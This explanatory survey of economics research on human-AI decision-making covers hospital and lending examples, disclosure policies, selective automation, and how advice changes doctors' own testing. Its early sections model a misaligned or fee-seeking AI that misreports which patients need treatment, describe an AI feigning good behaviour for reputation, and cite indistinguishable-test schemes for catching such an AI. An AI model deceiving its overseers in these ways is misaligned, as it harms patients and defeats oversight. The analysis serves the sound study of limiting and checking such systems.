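Quotas alone leave the exchange between gain and loss at one for one. Improving it requires a limit on what the attributes can reveal. The new version works out the best limits for every group. In groups where more than half need treatment, the limits are reversed, so evidence may be decisive against treatment but not for it. The order in which the hospital gives up on the AI now depends only on how far the share of a group that needs treatment is from 50%. Fudenberg and Liang's formulas give these cut-offs for three example age groups.

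| Age group | Share who benefit from treatment | Weight at which to shut the AI out |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 90% |
| 40–75 | 70% | 71% |
| Over 75 | 10% | 56% |

The oldest group loses the AI first because the floor can't be higher than the group's average. If only 10% of patients benefit, the AI can always find some whose chance of benefiting is 10% or less, whereas in the youngest group the hospital can insist on a floor of a third or more. The 90% figure is less reckless than it looks, because just below each cut-off the hospital leaves the AI hardly any patients to choose. When the harm of needless treatment differs from the benefit of correct treatment, the threshold is no longer 50%, and the order in which groups lose the AI changes too. Whatever the order, a patient's age could determine whether an AI helps decide their treatment, which is also a question of fairness.

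A quota also changes the doctor's role. In the first version she acts on a reported probability, but with a quota she must treat whomever the AI selects. The hospital has then delegated the decision to the AI instead of just taking its advice.

### An AI that is merely greedy

Both versions assume that the AI's goal is either the same as the hospital's or its exact opposite. A commercial product is more likely to resemble the company that earns a fee for every treatment. Such a company can do as much harm as an enemy. This happens in the group with 40% in need if the hospital isolates the 400 patients who need treatment and sets no quota. The company can then get at most 600 patients treated, and only by telling the lie in the table above.

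The hedge works much better against a greedy company than its worst case suggests. If the hospital isolates just under 200 patients, all of whom need treatment, the company earns most by truthfully reporting that they need it, and the patients gain almost 200 instead of losing 600. This depends on the attribute marking patients who need treatment, because the company would recommend treating them either way.

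Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment for future work, and note that their argument for simple two-way splits does not extend to a third, partly aligned type of AI. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) takes a different approach. It argues that delegating particular kinds of decision to a moderately misaligned AI can be rational if the AI improves accuracy or reach enough, but proves that delegating everything requires nearly perfect alignment. This is consistent with limiting the AI's influence to a few patients, although the paper does not identify which ones.

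### How hostile is nature?

The worst case combines a misaligned AI with the most harmful possible relationship between attribute and need, and the best case combines two pieces of good luck. The two need not go together. In an appendix to the September version, Fudenberg and Liang separate them for a group with less than a third in need. With 300 of 1,000 patients in need and 300 isolated, the payoffs are:

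| | Most favourable relationship | Least favourable relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | +300 | 0 |
| Misaligned AI | 0 | -300 |

An aligned AI does no harm when the attribute is useless, because it reports this and the hospital treats nobody. When the attribute marks the patients in need, a misaligned AI reports that the attribute is useless, because recommending treatment would help them. If the hospital gives the least favourable relationship probability *b*, trust is worthwhile as long as *a* is below 1 - *b*. The cut-off is therefore 1/2 only when *b* is 1/2. It rises to 80% when *b* is 20% and falls to 20% when *b* is 80%.

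Even this version covers only the extremes. If a hospital picks attributes without knowing anything about them, most will probably be almost unrelated to need, and an aligned AI would gain little from them. A misaligned AI could still do damage by having 300 average patients treated, since 90 would benefit and 210 would not, for a loss of 120. Assuming that gain and loss are symmetric therefore seems to overstate the AI's value when the hospital chooses attributes blindly, and may understate it when the hospital has medical reasons to expect an attribute to matter.

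Fudenberg and Liang also assume that the hospital can find or construct an attribute with any frequency it wants in each group. Their example is a TikTok account, which is common among young patients and rare among older ones. A hospital can probably get the frequencies roughly right by making a variable coarser or adding noise to it. It is harder to make sure that the AI cannot infer the withheld details from the ones it sees, a problem their model leaves out.

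In the model, the decision also happens only once. In a real hospital, if 600 patients had a treatment and none improved, somebody would eventually notice. An AI that cared about its later influence might therefore behave well for a while, as in the models of reputation. Fudenberg and Liang point out that relying on the AI early would show whether it is aligned, at the risk of early harm. They also cite Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, who propose testing an AI on tasks it cannot tell apart from real ones. With enough tests, a misaligned AI either reveals that it is misaligned or has to behave well throughout. A hospital that could run such tests would have less need to withhold information.

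### Limiting the response instead

Often a hospital cannot choose what information the algorithm gets, because the software reads the whole record or the vendor won't change it. Doctors can still limit how much its reports change their beliefs. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study a person whose adviser reports truthfully with a known probability and may otherwise say anything. She wants the rule that guarantees the highest average result. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a disease, the best rule is to take reported probabilities at face value within a range, the "trust region", and to treat any report outside it as the nearest end of the range.

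Suppose an honest algorithm's probabilities would be spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A doctor matches the intensity of treatment to the probability of disease, and her loss is the square of any error. If the algorithm has an 8/9 chance of being honest, the trust region, the range of reports she takes at face value, runs from 25% to 75%. She accepts a report of 60% but treats a report of 95% as 75%. She discounts extreme reports because a misaligned algorithm does the most damage with them. The region shrinks as honesty becomes less likely, and when the probability of honesty is 1/2 or less, she ignores the algorithm.

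If a doctor can only treat or not treat, and has no evidence of her own, trimming extreme reports does not help. She should normally believe every report or none, and none if the algorithm is more likely to be misaligned than honest. This matches the cut-off of 1/2 in Fudenberg and Liang's basic model, but it depends on having only two possibilities. With many possible diagnoses, the required probability of honesty can be much lower, in some cases one divided by the number of possibilities. If there are ten possible diseases, an algorithm with a 15% chance of being honest could therefore be worth listening to.

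The two models lead to opposite advice about sharing information. In Dworczak and Smolin's, the doctor should never tell the algorithm what she has found out herself. She knows how her evidence relates to the disease, so she can combine it with the algorithm's report herself, and sharing it would only help a misaligned algorithm mislead her. In Fudenberg and Liang's, the hospital has attributes it cannot interpret, which are useless to it unless the AI sees them. By this reasoning, a doctor should withhold an examination result she understands, but consider sharing a scan or genetic sequence she cannot read.

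## Showing a score, a coarse label or nothing

Suppose the hospital trusts its algorithm and wants the same outcomes as the doctor. If she were a perfect Bayesian who knew how the algorithm's scores relate to need, the hospital should show her the exact score, because the extra information could not make her decisions worse. But a real doctor may give a score too little weight, or think less carefully once she has seen it. The hospital therefore needs a disclosure policy, a rule that determines what she sees for each assessment the algorithm makes. It can show her the exact score, a coarse label such as "high risk", or nothing. It can also use selective automation, in which the algorithm decides some cases alone and leaves the rest to her.

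Researchers cannot test every possible policy. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) shows how to find the best one from a single curve, *V*(*x*), which gives the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing a calibrated probability *x*. To estimate the curve, a researcher shows people exact scores and measures how often they are right at each score.

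### Reading the curve

Suppose benefit and harm are equal, so only the number of correct decisions matters. A doctor decides correctly for 62% of patients when she sees a score of 50%, for 70% when she sees 70%, and for 84% when she sees 90%. The hospital has 100 patients with a score of 50% and 100 with a score of 90%.

| Policy | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Show "70%" for everyone | 70 + 70 = 140 |
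| Show the exact scores | 62 + 84 = 146 |
| Show the 50% scores, automate the 90% cases | 62 + 90 = 152 |

Showing "70%" for everyone is honest, since 70% of the 200 patients need treatment, but it leads to worse decisions than showing the exact scores. This is because *V* is convex, or bends upwards. The average of its values at 50% and 90% is 73%, while its value at 70% is only 70%. If *V* is convex everywhere, the hospital can never gain by merging scores, which economists call pooling.

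The last row of the table is better still because the doctor does not make full use of high scores. An algorithm acting alone is right with probability *x* if it treats and 1 - *x* if it does not, so its best accuracy is max(*x*, 1 - *x*). At a score of 90%, the algorithm is right 90% of the time and the doctor 84%. The algorithm should decide wherever *V*(*x*) is below max(*x*, 1 - *x*). A perfect Bayesian would never fall below that level, because she would do at least as well as someone who copied the algorithm.

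Pooling can help if *V* is not convex. Suppose another doctor examines patients carefully only when the score leaves her unsure. She is right for 78% of patients when she sees 50%, but at 30% or 70% she follows the score and is right for 70%. With 100 patients at 30% and 100 at 70%, she makes 140 correct decisions if the software shows exact scores and 156 if it shows "50%" for all of them.

A doctor might instead respond too little to extreme scores. Suppose she is right for 80% of patients with a score of 80%, 86% with a score of 90% and 88% with a score of 100%. If 100 patients score 80% and another 100 score 100%, showing her "90%" for all of them raises her correct decisions from 168 to 172 out of 200. Automating these decisions would give 180, so this kind of pooling is useful mainly where a human has to decide.

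Agarwal and colleagues find the best policy in general by using the method Kamenica and Gentzkow applied to a designer with its own aims. They replace the designer's payoff with max(*V*(*x*), *x*, 1 - *x*), or with *V*(*x*) alone if automation is not allowed.

### When one number is not enough

The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees, not on how it is worded or the mix of cases behind it. For example, it assumes she is equally accurate whether "50%" covers only patients with a score of exactly 50% or equal numbers of patients at 0% and 100%.

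This fails if the doctor has the same evidence as the algorithm, for example if both have read the same scan and drawn the same conclusions from it. When the exact score is 50%, she has no other information and is right half the time, but when the "50%" is a mixture of 0% and 100%, she already knows which patients are which and is always right. No single value of *V*(50%) can therefore describe both cases.

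The assumption holds for a Bayesian whose evidence is independent of the algorithm's, given the true state. It also allows for human failings such as overconfidence, or putting in less effort when the AI seems sure, as long as these reactions depend only on the probability shown. In practice, the person's evidence and the algorithm's probably overlap somewhat. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between people's unaided judgments and the AI's was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones.

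### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each statement. The model had no web access in this experiment, but participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20 that rose with the accuracy of their estimates.

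People were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but on different statements. When the AI showed 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they clearly had or found information that its score did not reflect. When the AI was confident, they would have done better to copy it. At a score of 24%, for example, they were right about 73% of the time, while calling every such statement false would have been right 76% of the time. At scores below 33% and above 69%, the estimated *V* was lower than the AI's own accuracy. The *V* curve was also close to convex, so the best policy was to automate the cases with those scores and show people the exact score for the rest.

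Agarwal and colleagues then tested five policies on 2,000 new participants in September 2024, with eight statements per person under each policy. They filed an amended plan for this stage on 30 August, according to the trial's online registration, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024).

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Realised accuracy |
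|---|---|---|
| Automation of confident cases, score shown for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automation of confident cases, no score for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see a three-way label | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without help | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The three-way label resembles a traffic light, with bands for likely false, uncertain and likely true. Participants saw the average score in each band (24%, 57% or 81%) instead of a colour. The experiment therefore tests coarse information, but it provides little evidence about whether colours or words would work as well as numbers.

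Automating the cases where the algorithm was confident raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over showing people every score. Showing people the algorithm's scores for the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. *V* is nearly flat for scores between 33% and 69%, so people do about equally well whichever of these scores they see. Nearly all the benefit of combining people and AI came from dividing the statements between them. Automation also reduced the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to 20 when they saw scores and 16 when they didn't.

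When people had to decide every case, the AI's score raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points. This was a little over half the predicted gain, partly because people without help did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this happened because statements on which the AI is confident are also easier for people, which breaks their assumption slightly. Accuracy with full scores was lower, at 72.3% instead of 73.5%, but both figures come from the same policy, so the drop reflects some difference between the two stages and is not evidence against the assumption.

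The curve still predicted behaviour much better than the common shortcut of measuring people's accuracy without help and assuming it stays fixed. The shortcut would predict 61% accuracy in the lowest band of the three-way label and 74% in the highest. People reached 73% and 78%, close to the 73% and 79% predicted from *V*.

A hospital could also ask doctors for their own estimates and let software combine them with the algorithm's. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best combination would have been right 75.3% of the time in their experiment, hardly more than the 74.9% from selective automation with scores. Doctors who wanted to influence the result would also have a reason to exaggerate their estimates.

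### Overrating one's own evidence

A person who overrules a confident AI may underrate the AI or overrate her own evidence, and *V* looks the same in both cases. To tell these cases apart, Agarwal and colleagues used the judgments people made without help to estimate how informative their own evidence was. They then compared how strongly people reacted to the AI and to their own evidence with how strongly they should have reacted under Bayes' rule.

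A standard model of such errors raises the odds from each source to a power. An exponent of 1 gives the source the correct weight, a lower exponent gives it too little, and a higher one gives it too much. The participants' exponents were 0.8 for the AI's odds and 1.6 for their own.

Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false beforehand. A participant's own evidence suggests a 25% chance that it is true, which is odds of 1/3, and the AI independently shows 80%, which is odds of 4. Bayes' rule gives 4 × 1/3 = 1.33, a probability of 57%, so she should answer "true". With the measured exponents, she arrives at

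4^0.8 × (1/3)^1.6 ≈ 0.52

This is a probability of 34%, so she answers "false". If she gave the AI its full weight, her estimate would rise only to 41%, and she would still wrongly answer "false". Giving her own evidence its proper weight would raise it to just above 50%.

Correcting how much weight people gave the AI's advice would have raised their overall accuracy by 0.1 points, while correcting their overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7, out of a possible 2.2. Of the statements people declared certainly false, 29% were true. These participants would therefore have gained more from learning how unreliable their own judgments were than from being persuaded that the AI was reliable.

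This may not apply to doctors. In an earlier experiment, radiologists gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate their own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the reverse. They did not register this part of the analysis in advance, and it assumes that all participants combine evidence in the same way.

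If people respond too little to scores, exaggerating the scores may help, but only until people learn what the exaggerated scores mean. For the fact-checkers, a designer who expected people to keep reacting to scores as before would show 100% for any score of 75% or more and 0% for any score of 32% or less. The designer would expect an accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 73.5% from honest scores. Once people learned what the exaggerated scores meant, the predicted accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly worse than with honest scores, because the exaggeration would only hide differences such as that between 80% and 95%.

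### A better AI and the last word

GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment began, but AI has improved a great deal since. Because *V* describes people and not a particular AI, Agarwal and colleagues could combine it with a newer model's scores without running another experiment. They did this on a sample of 5,000 statements for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, one of the leading models in mid-2026.

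| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the score | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best selective automation | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Giving people the last word on every statement raises accuracy slightly with GPT-4o but lowers it by more than three points with Sol, because people overrule Sol too often when it is right. The best policy still leaves about one statement in seven to people, but this barely raises accuracy. Most of these statements have scores near the edges of the range where people do better, so people are only slightly more accurate on them than the AI.

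These figures depend on people reacting to a score from Sol as they did to the same score from GPT-4o. They also depend on people having as much to add as before, which seems doubtful because Sol can look up the same pages that participants used. Sol may also be more accurate than the table suggests. In 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked, the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous. For both reasons, people probably contribute even less than these figures indicate.

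A rule that a human must approve every decision therefore reduces accuracy on tasks like this one, and the loss grows as AI improves unless people learn to defer to it more often. A society may still want the rule, for instance to keep somebody responsible for the outcome. The loss may be smaller in medicine, where a doctor can examine the patient and learn things that are in no database.

### When a two-way label beats the full score

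In the fact-checking experiment, coarse labels did about as well as exact scores. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found a case where coarse labels do better. They recruited 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience to decide on real past loan applications, and paid them a bonus of 10 cents for each correct decision. The specialists saw either no AI assessment, an AI's exact probability of repayment, or only whether that probability was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

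With the 50% cut-off, participants were 4 percentage points more accurate than with the exact probability and decided about 7% faster. They were also 6 points more accurate than with no AI. Over half preferred a two-way label or no AI to the exact probability, even though their pay depended on getting decisions right.

Less information can lead to better decisions. Suppose a loan officer averages her estimate of the chance of repayment with the AI's and approves a loan if the result is above 50%. She gives each of 200 applications a 35% chance. The AI gives half of them 60% and the other half 90%, so the applications labelled "above 50%" have an average AI score of 75%.

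| AI score | Her view with the exact score | Her view with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 47.5%, denies | 55%, approves |
| 90% | 62.5%, approves | 55%, approves |

Suppose the AI's score already reflects everything she knows. The true repayment rates are then 60% and 90%, and her own estimate adds no information. With exact scores she makes 40 + 90 = 130 correct decisions, and with the label she makes 60 + 90 = 150. The label helps because it groups the applications she would wrongly reject with others she would approve, so she approves them all.

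Suppose instead that her evidence is independent of the AI's, and that good and bad loans are equally common beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the true repayment rates for the same applications are then about 45% and 83%, so she is now right to reject the first group. Exact scores lead to 55 + 83 = 138 correct decisions, while the label leads to 45 + 83 = 128.

The main theoretical difference between the two studies is whether people could add to the AI's prediction. In the loan experiment, the specialists' opinions did not help to predict repayment once the AI's score was known. The fact-checkers could add information because they could search the web and GPT-4o could not, and this mattered most when the AI's confidence was low. The two theories also start from different assumptions. Dreyfuss and Hoong assume that people never become less willing to approve when the score is higher or their own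 evidence is stronger. They do not assume that accuracy depends only on the probability shown, which would be false when the AI and the human share so much evidence.

A calculation by Agarwal and colleagues supports this explanation. If a person has nothing to add, the designer's aim is to get her to agree with the AI. They used their own data to work out the best policy for that aim without automation, and the result was also a two-way label, with a cut-off just above 50%. The studies differ in other ways, such as the task and the participants' experience, so shared evidence may not be the whole explanation.

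A label can also lead to worse decisions than the exact score. If the officer in the example gives the applications only a 20% chance, she still approves those with a visible score of 90%, because the average of the two figures is 55%. With the label, her average is 47.5%, so she rejects all 200, and only 50 of those decisions are correct if the AI already knows everything she does. Whether a label helps therefore depends on how many people hold such strong opinions. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knew what the person thought about each case, a suitably chosen two-way label would always beat the exact score for someone who departs from Bayes' rule. If the designer doesn't know this, they recommend the cut-off at which the AI would act if it were deciding alone. In a clinic, this is the treatment threshold, so a label for a treatment with a 10% threshold should divide patients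 at 10%.

But if the human has nothing to add, automation is better than any label. The 4-point gain closed only 40% of the gap between the specialists' decisions with exact scores and the best possible decisions, which in this setting means following the AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong have in mind cases where automation is not allowed, such as mortgages, where lenders keep people in charge partly because they remain legally liable.

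A hospital choosing between scores and labels could first find out whether its doctors' judgment adds any information to the score. It could record their opinions before they see the score, then compare patients with the same score to see whether those the doctors were worried about needed treatment more often than the others.

### Advice for the cases where people need it

Instead of labelling every case, an algorithm can give no recommendation on some of them. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) treats this as a third option beside "yes" and "no". A person who complies follows the recommendation when there is one and otherwise makes her own decision. A recommendation to hire therefore changes the decision only for applicants she would have rejected but now accepts, and the quality of the other applicants doesn't affect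 its value.

They tested this idea with 1,083 people in a hiring game. Each person decided on 25 fictional applicants, knowing whether each one wanted a job in engineering, sales or communications. The algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Perfect use of either the role or the personality type alone would make 76% of decisions correct.

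| Algorithm | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | People's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | reject | hire | hire | hire | 76.2% |
| Complementary | reject | hire | hire | reject | 81.6% |
| Triage | reject | silent | hire | hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | reject | silent | hire | reject | 80.1% |

The predictive algorithm makes the best decision for each type on its own. It recommends hiring type E because three of the five type-E applicants are good. But two of those three are engineers, whom people would hire anyway. Only one of the other three type-E applicants is good, so the complementary algorithm recommends rejecting type E and relies on people to overrule it for the engineers.

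The complementary algorithm's recommendations were right for 72% of applicants, compared with 76% for the predictive algorithm's. Yet people made better decisions with the complementary algorithm, by more than five points, and they departed from its recommendations more often (26% of the time, against 20%). A manager who chose between the two by their accuracy, or by how often people followed them, would have picked the one that led to worse decisions.

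The evidence for withholding recommendations is mixed. The triage algorithm differed from the predictive one only in giving no recommendation for types B and C, and performance was 2.6 points better with it. Withholding recommendations for the same types in the complementary algorithm brought no improvement. A perfectly rational person would have done best with complementary triage, making only one mistake in 25. But real people did not always use their own information well when they got no recommendation, and McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that the more complicated rule also confused them. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) argue that withholding a recommendation may also help when people fear the consequences of overruling one.

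The results also depended on whether people understood the algorithm. The game showed them which recommendation went with which personality type, but 376 of the 961 people with an algorithm got at least one question about it wrong. The differences between the algorithms were mostly too noisy to detect in that group, while the results for everyone else were stronger than in the whole sample.

### Learning how people respond

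McLaughlin and Spiess could design the complementary algorithm because they had invented the applicants and knew which ones people would find easy. A hospital usually has only records of what its doctors decided without help and, at best, what the right decision would have been. For such cases, they propose learning from the mistakes in past decisions. Suppose that, in hiring, wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting someone are equally bad, and people are no more likely to comply when they are wrong than when they are right. The algorithm should then recommend hiring a type of applicant if more than half of those people rejected were good, and recommend rejecting the type if more than half of those they hired were bad. If both are true, it should make whichever recommendation reduces mistakes more, and if neither is true, it should make no recommendation.

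When people played the hiring game without help, every type-D applicant they rejected was good, so the algorithm should recommend hiring type D. Of the type-A applicants they hired, 43% were bad, so it should give no recommendation for type A.

If people are more likely to comply when they would otherwise have been wrong, recommendations do less damage and the algorithm can make them more often. With the numbers from the game, it should recommend rejecting type A once people are about 1.3 times as likely to comply when they would have been wrong as when they would have been right. It becomes identical to the successful complementary algorithm only when they are about four times as likely. Nobody can estimate this ratio from records of unaided decisions, because those records contain no recommendations.

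A hospital could measure compliance directly by randomly assigning doctors different recommendation rules and keeping, for each type of patient, the recommendation that led to the best decisions. When McLaughlin and Spiess applied this method to their five groups, it selected the triage algorithm. If people had responded to each recommendation the same way regardless of which rule it came from, the triage algorithm would have done at least as well as the best group, which got 81.6% of decisions right. But the group that used the triage algorithm got only 78.8% right.

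Some of the difference may be chance, but people also have reason to respond differently. Under the complementary algorithm, "hire" means that an applicant is of type B, C or D, and under triage it means D or E. A sales applicant labelled "hire" is therefore certain to be good under the complementary algorithm but has only an even chance of being good under triage. A hospital that combines the best parts of several old rules should test the new rule as a whole before relying on it.

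## How advice changes the information people gather for themselves

In most of the examples so far, the doctor's own evidence was the same whether or not she saw the algorithm's advice. In practice, she decides what information to gather, and a reassuring score may lead her to order fewer tests. This can make her decisions worse even if the algorithm is honest and she is perfectly rational.

In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 patients need treatment. Suppose a test shows for certain whether a patient needs it, and each test takes effort that the doctor values at 0.1, on the scale where a correct treatment is worth 1. Without the algorithm, a test gains 0.2 on average, so she tests everyone and treats exactly the 200 who need it. With the original algorithm, she still tests the 240 flagged patients. But only 5.3% of the others need treatment, so testing one of them gains 0.053 on average,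 less than the 0.1 of effort it takes. She leaves them untested, and 40 people go without a treatment they need.

| Per 1,000 patients | Decision quality | Cost of tests | Quality minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Rough algorithm | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Original algorithm | 160 | 24 | 136 |

The rough algorithm flags only 60% of the patients who need treatment and 30% of the others. Of the patients it does not flag, 12.5% need treatment, so she still tests everybody and misses nobody. She therefore makes worse treatment decisions with the better algorithm.

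Whether this is a loss depends on whose interests count. The doctor saves effort worth 76 and her patients lose 40, so a hospital that can use her time elsewhere might welcome the change. But it is worse for the 40 patients who go untreated, and an auditor who sees only patient outcomes would count it as a loss.

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a recruiter who can similarly pay a fixed cost to learn the truth about a candidate. The recruiter's accuracy is perfect with a useless AI, because she checks everyone, and with a perfect AI, because she doesn't need to check, but it is lower with an AI in between. Underrating the AI can even help in this model, but only because the test is never wrong. If the doctor wrongly believed that 12% of unflagged patients needed treatment, she would test them all and miss nobody.

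### When advice cannot lower quality

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study the problem more generally. A person hears the AI's advice, chooses what further evidence to gather, and then acts. She maximises decision quality minus the cost of the evidence, but the analyst judges her by decision quality alone, because outsiders can seldom observe her effort. The cost of evidence is the amount by which it reduces her uncertainty:

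cost = Φ(belief before) - average of Φ(belief after)

Here Φ is a measure of uncertainty, such as Shannon entropy, which is -Σ *p* log *p* over the possible states.

Let *G*(*μ*) be the average quality of a decision maker's final decision when she starts from belief *μ* and gathers whatever evidence is best for her. Advice moves her from her prior to one of several possible posteriors, which average out to the prior, so it cannot lower average quality if *G* is convex. Chen and colleagues prove that if *G* is not convex, advice lowers average quality for some prior and some signal with two possible values.

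They also prove that *G* is always convex when there are only two states, such as "needs treatment" and "does not". Suppose the doctor does best to investigate whenever the probability of need is between 20% and 80%, and to stop when she reaches either figure. With costs of this kind, those stopping points are the same wherever in the range she starts. If advice moves her from 50% to 80%, she no longer investigates, but she is already as sure as her own investigation could have made her. If treatment gains 1 when it is needed and loses 1 when it is not, *G* is zero up to 20%, rises in a straight line to 0.6 at 80%, and then rises twice as steeply. *G* is convex because its slope never falls.

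In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) studied a special case with two states and two actions. Machine input always improves accuracy in that case but can also make people work harder, according to a summary by ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where the research began.

The example of the 1,000 patients has only two states, yet the algorithm lowers quality. The theorem does not apply because the test costs 0.1 however sure the doctor already is. If the cost were instead proportional to *p*(1 - *p*), and were 0.1 when *p* is 20%, it would be about 0.03 when *p* is 5.3%. The doctor would then test the unflagged patients too, and quality would stay at 200.

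Both kinds of cost occur in medicine. A doctor who reads a patient's notes until she is satisfied will probably finish sooner if she was nearly sure to begin with, but a biopsy costs the same however sure she was beforehand. The theorem is therefore more reassuring about reading notes than about ordering laboratory tests.

### How an accurate alert can stop a useful search

With three states, advice can lower quality even if the cost of evidence falls as uncertainty falls. In Chen and colleagues' example, a treatment is worth +3 to severe patients and +1 to mild ones, but -3 to patients with a contraindication, a condition that makes the treatment harmful. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are severe, 300 are mild and 600 have the contraindication. The cost of evidence is the reduction in Shannon entropy it produces.

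Treating everyone would bring 300 + 300 - 1,800 = -1,200, so a doctor with no further evidence would treat nobody. But without the algorithm, investigating is worthwhile for her. Now suppose an algorithm gives an alert for every severe patient and nobody else.

| Per 1,000 patients | Without the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Severe patients treated | 86 | 100 |
| Mild patients treated | 133 | 0 |
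| Contraindicated patients treated | 9 | 0 |
| Decision quality | 364 | 300 |
| Cost of evidence | 244 | 0 |
| Quality minus cost | 120 | 300 |

Decision quality falls by 17.6% even though the alert is never wrong. The doctor treats at once when there is an alert, but without one she stops looking for information and does not treat. Chen and colleagues call this "concentrated shutdown".

With this measure of cost, a doctor who would otherwise not treat should investigate only if the average of *e*^(gain from treating) is above 1. For the original 1,000 patients it is 2.85, mainly because of the severe ones. For the 900 without an alert it is

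(1/3)*e*^1 + (2/3)*e*^(-3) ≈ 0.94

so the search is no longer worth its cost. The chance of finding a severe patient had justified the search, and she had found many of the mild patients along the way.

When there are two possible states, advice stops her investigating only if it makes her at least as sure as her own evidence would have. Here, the absence of an alert rules out severe disease but does not help her tell mild patients from contraindicated ones. Mild patients who would have benefited from treatment make up 22% of those she leaves untreated without the algorithm and 33% with it.

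The doctor herself gains from the alert, as she always does when the cost of gathering information is based on Shannon entropy. Chen and colleagues give an example with a different measure of uncertainty, where advice lowers decision quality by 22.5% and quality minus cost by 21.1%. In that example, free information can hurt even a rational person because the same evidence costs more, on average, after she hears the advice.

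### Attention spread too thin

Advice can also lower quality by redirecting a person's attention. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a triage nurse sorts each case into one of four categories, three serious and one routine. A correct label is worth 30 for a serious case and 5 for a routine one, and an incorrect label is worth nothing. Each serious category has a probability of 12.7%, and the routine one 62%. Gathering evidence takes a lot of effort, so she gathers little.

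Before any advice, guessing one of the serious categories is worth 3.8 on average, compared with 3.1 for guessing "routine". She therefore never uses the routine label and puts all her effort into telling the serious categories apart, which raises quality from 3.8 to 4.59.

In four cases out of five, the AI then tells her that the case has a 70% chance of being routine, a little higher than before. "Routine" is now the best guess, and she chooses it 85% of the time. In the remaining cases, the AI tells her that the serious categories are more likely, and she proceeds as before. The advice alone would raise the value of her best guess from 3.8 to 4.2, but her own evidence now adds only 0.37 instead of 0.79. Quality is therefore 4.57, slightly lower than without the AI.

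The loss is only 0.6%, and this kind of harm occurs only under special conditions. If the task is to find the right label and the effort of gathering information is measured using Shannon entropy, advice never lowers quality when all labels have equal stakes or when there are three or fewer labels. This rule does not cover the treatment example because its payoffs depend on more than whether the right state is named.

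### More informative or easier to read

Chen and colleagues show that wherever advice can be harmful, decision quality can first fall and then rise as the advice becomes more informative. If the severe-disease alert worked for a random half of patients, and the doctor knew which ones, quality would be 332, halfway between 364 with no algorithm and 300 with the alert working for everyone. If the algorithm also fully diagnosed some patients, quality would rise again, towards 600. But it would have to diagnose more than 21% of patients before decisions were as good as with no algorithm.

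Making advice easier to read can have the same effect. In another example, the effort needed to interpret the AI's output varies. When interpretation takes no effort, the person's decision quality is 6.6% lower than without the AI, because the advice discourages her from looking further. When it takes some effort, quality is 7.0% lower, because she learns less from the AI but still does not look for much herself. She ignores the output and returns to her original performance only when it is too much trouble to read. A hospital trying out a clearer display should therefore also count the follow-up tests its doctors order.

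In this theory, a complete and effortless diagnosis is always best, because it leaves nothing to investigate. This changes if taking in the adviser's information also requires attention. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) describes a teacher who wants a student to do well in an exam where each answer is "true", "false" or "uncertain". The student wants a good score but also wants to limit the effort of studying. If studying takes moderate effort, the teacher can do best by presenting some true or false answers as uncertain, because the student then pays more attention to the remaining distinctions. If there are only two possible answers, the teacher should always reveal everything.

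### When effort comes before the advice

The doctor described by Chen and colleagues sees the advice first and can save her effort for the cases it leaves unclear. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider a person who must choose her effort before she sees the AI's output. A doctor might face this choice if she must decide how thoroughly to study a case before a meeting where she will see the software's plan.

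Suppose the doctor's effort *e* is the probability that she finds out what each treatment plan is worth, and *E* is the probability that the AI does. Whoever has the final say picks their favourite plan if they know the plans' values, and otherwise accepts the other's suggestion. The AI favours the hospital's preferred plan, which is worth 1 to the hospital and *β* to the doctor. Her own favourite is worth 1 to her and *α* to the hospital. If effort costs her *e*²/2, her best choice is

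*e* = 1 - *βE* if she has the final say

*e* = 1 - *E* if the AI has it

She works less as the AI improves, and even less if the AI can overrule her. The table shows the hospital's average payoff when *α* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.5.

| AI's chance of knowing the plans' values | Doctor decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
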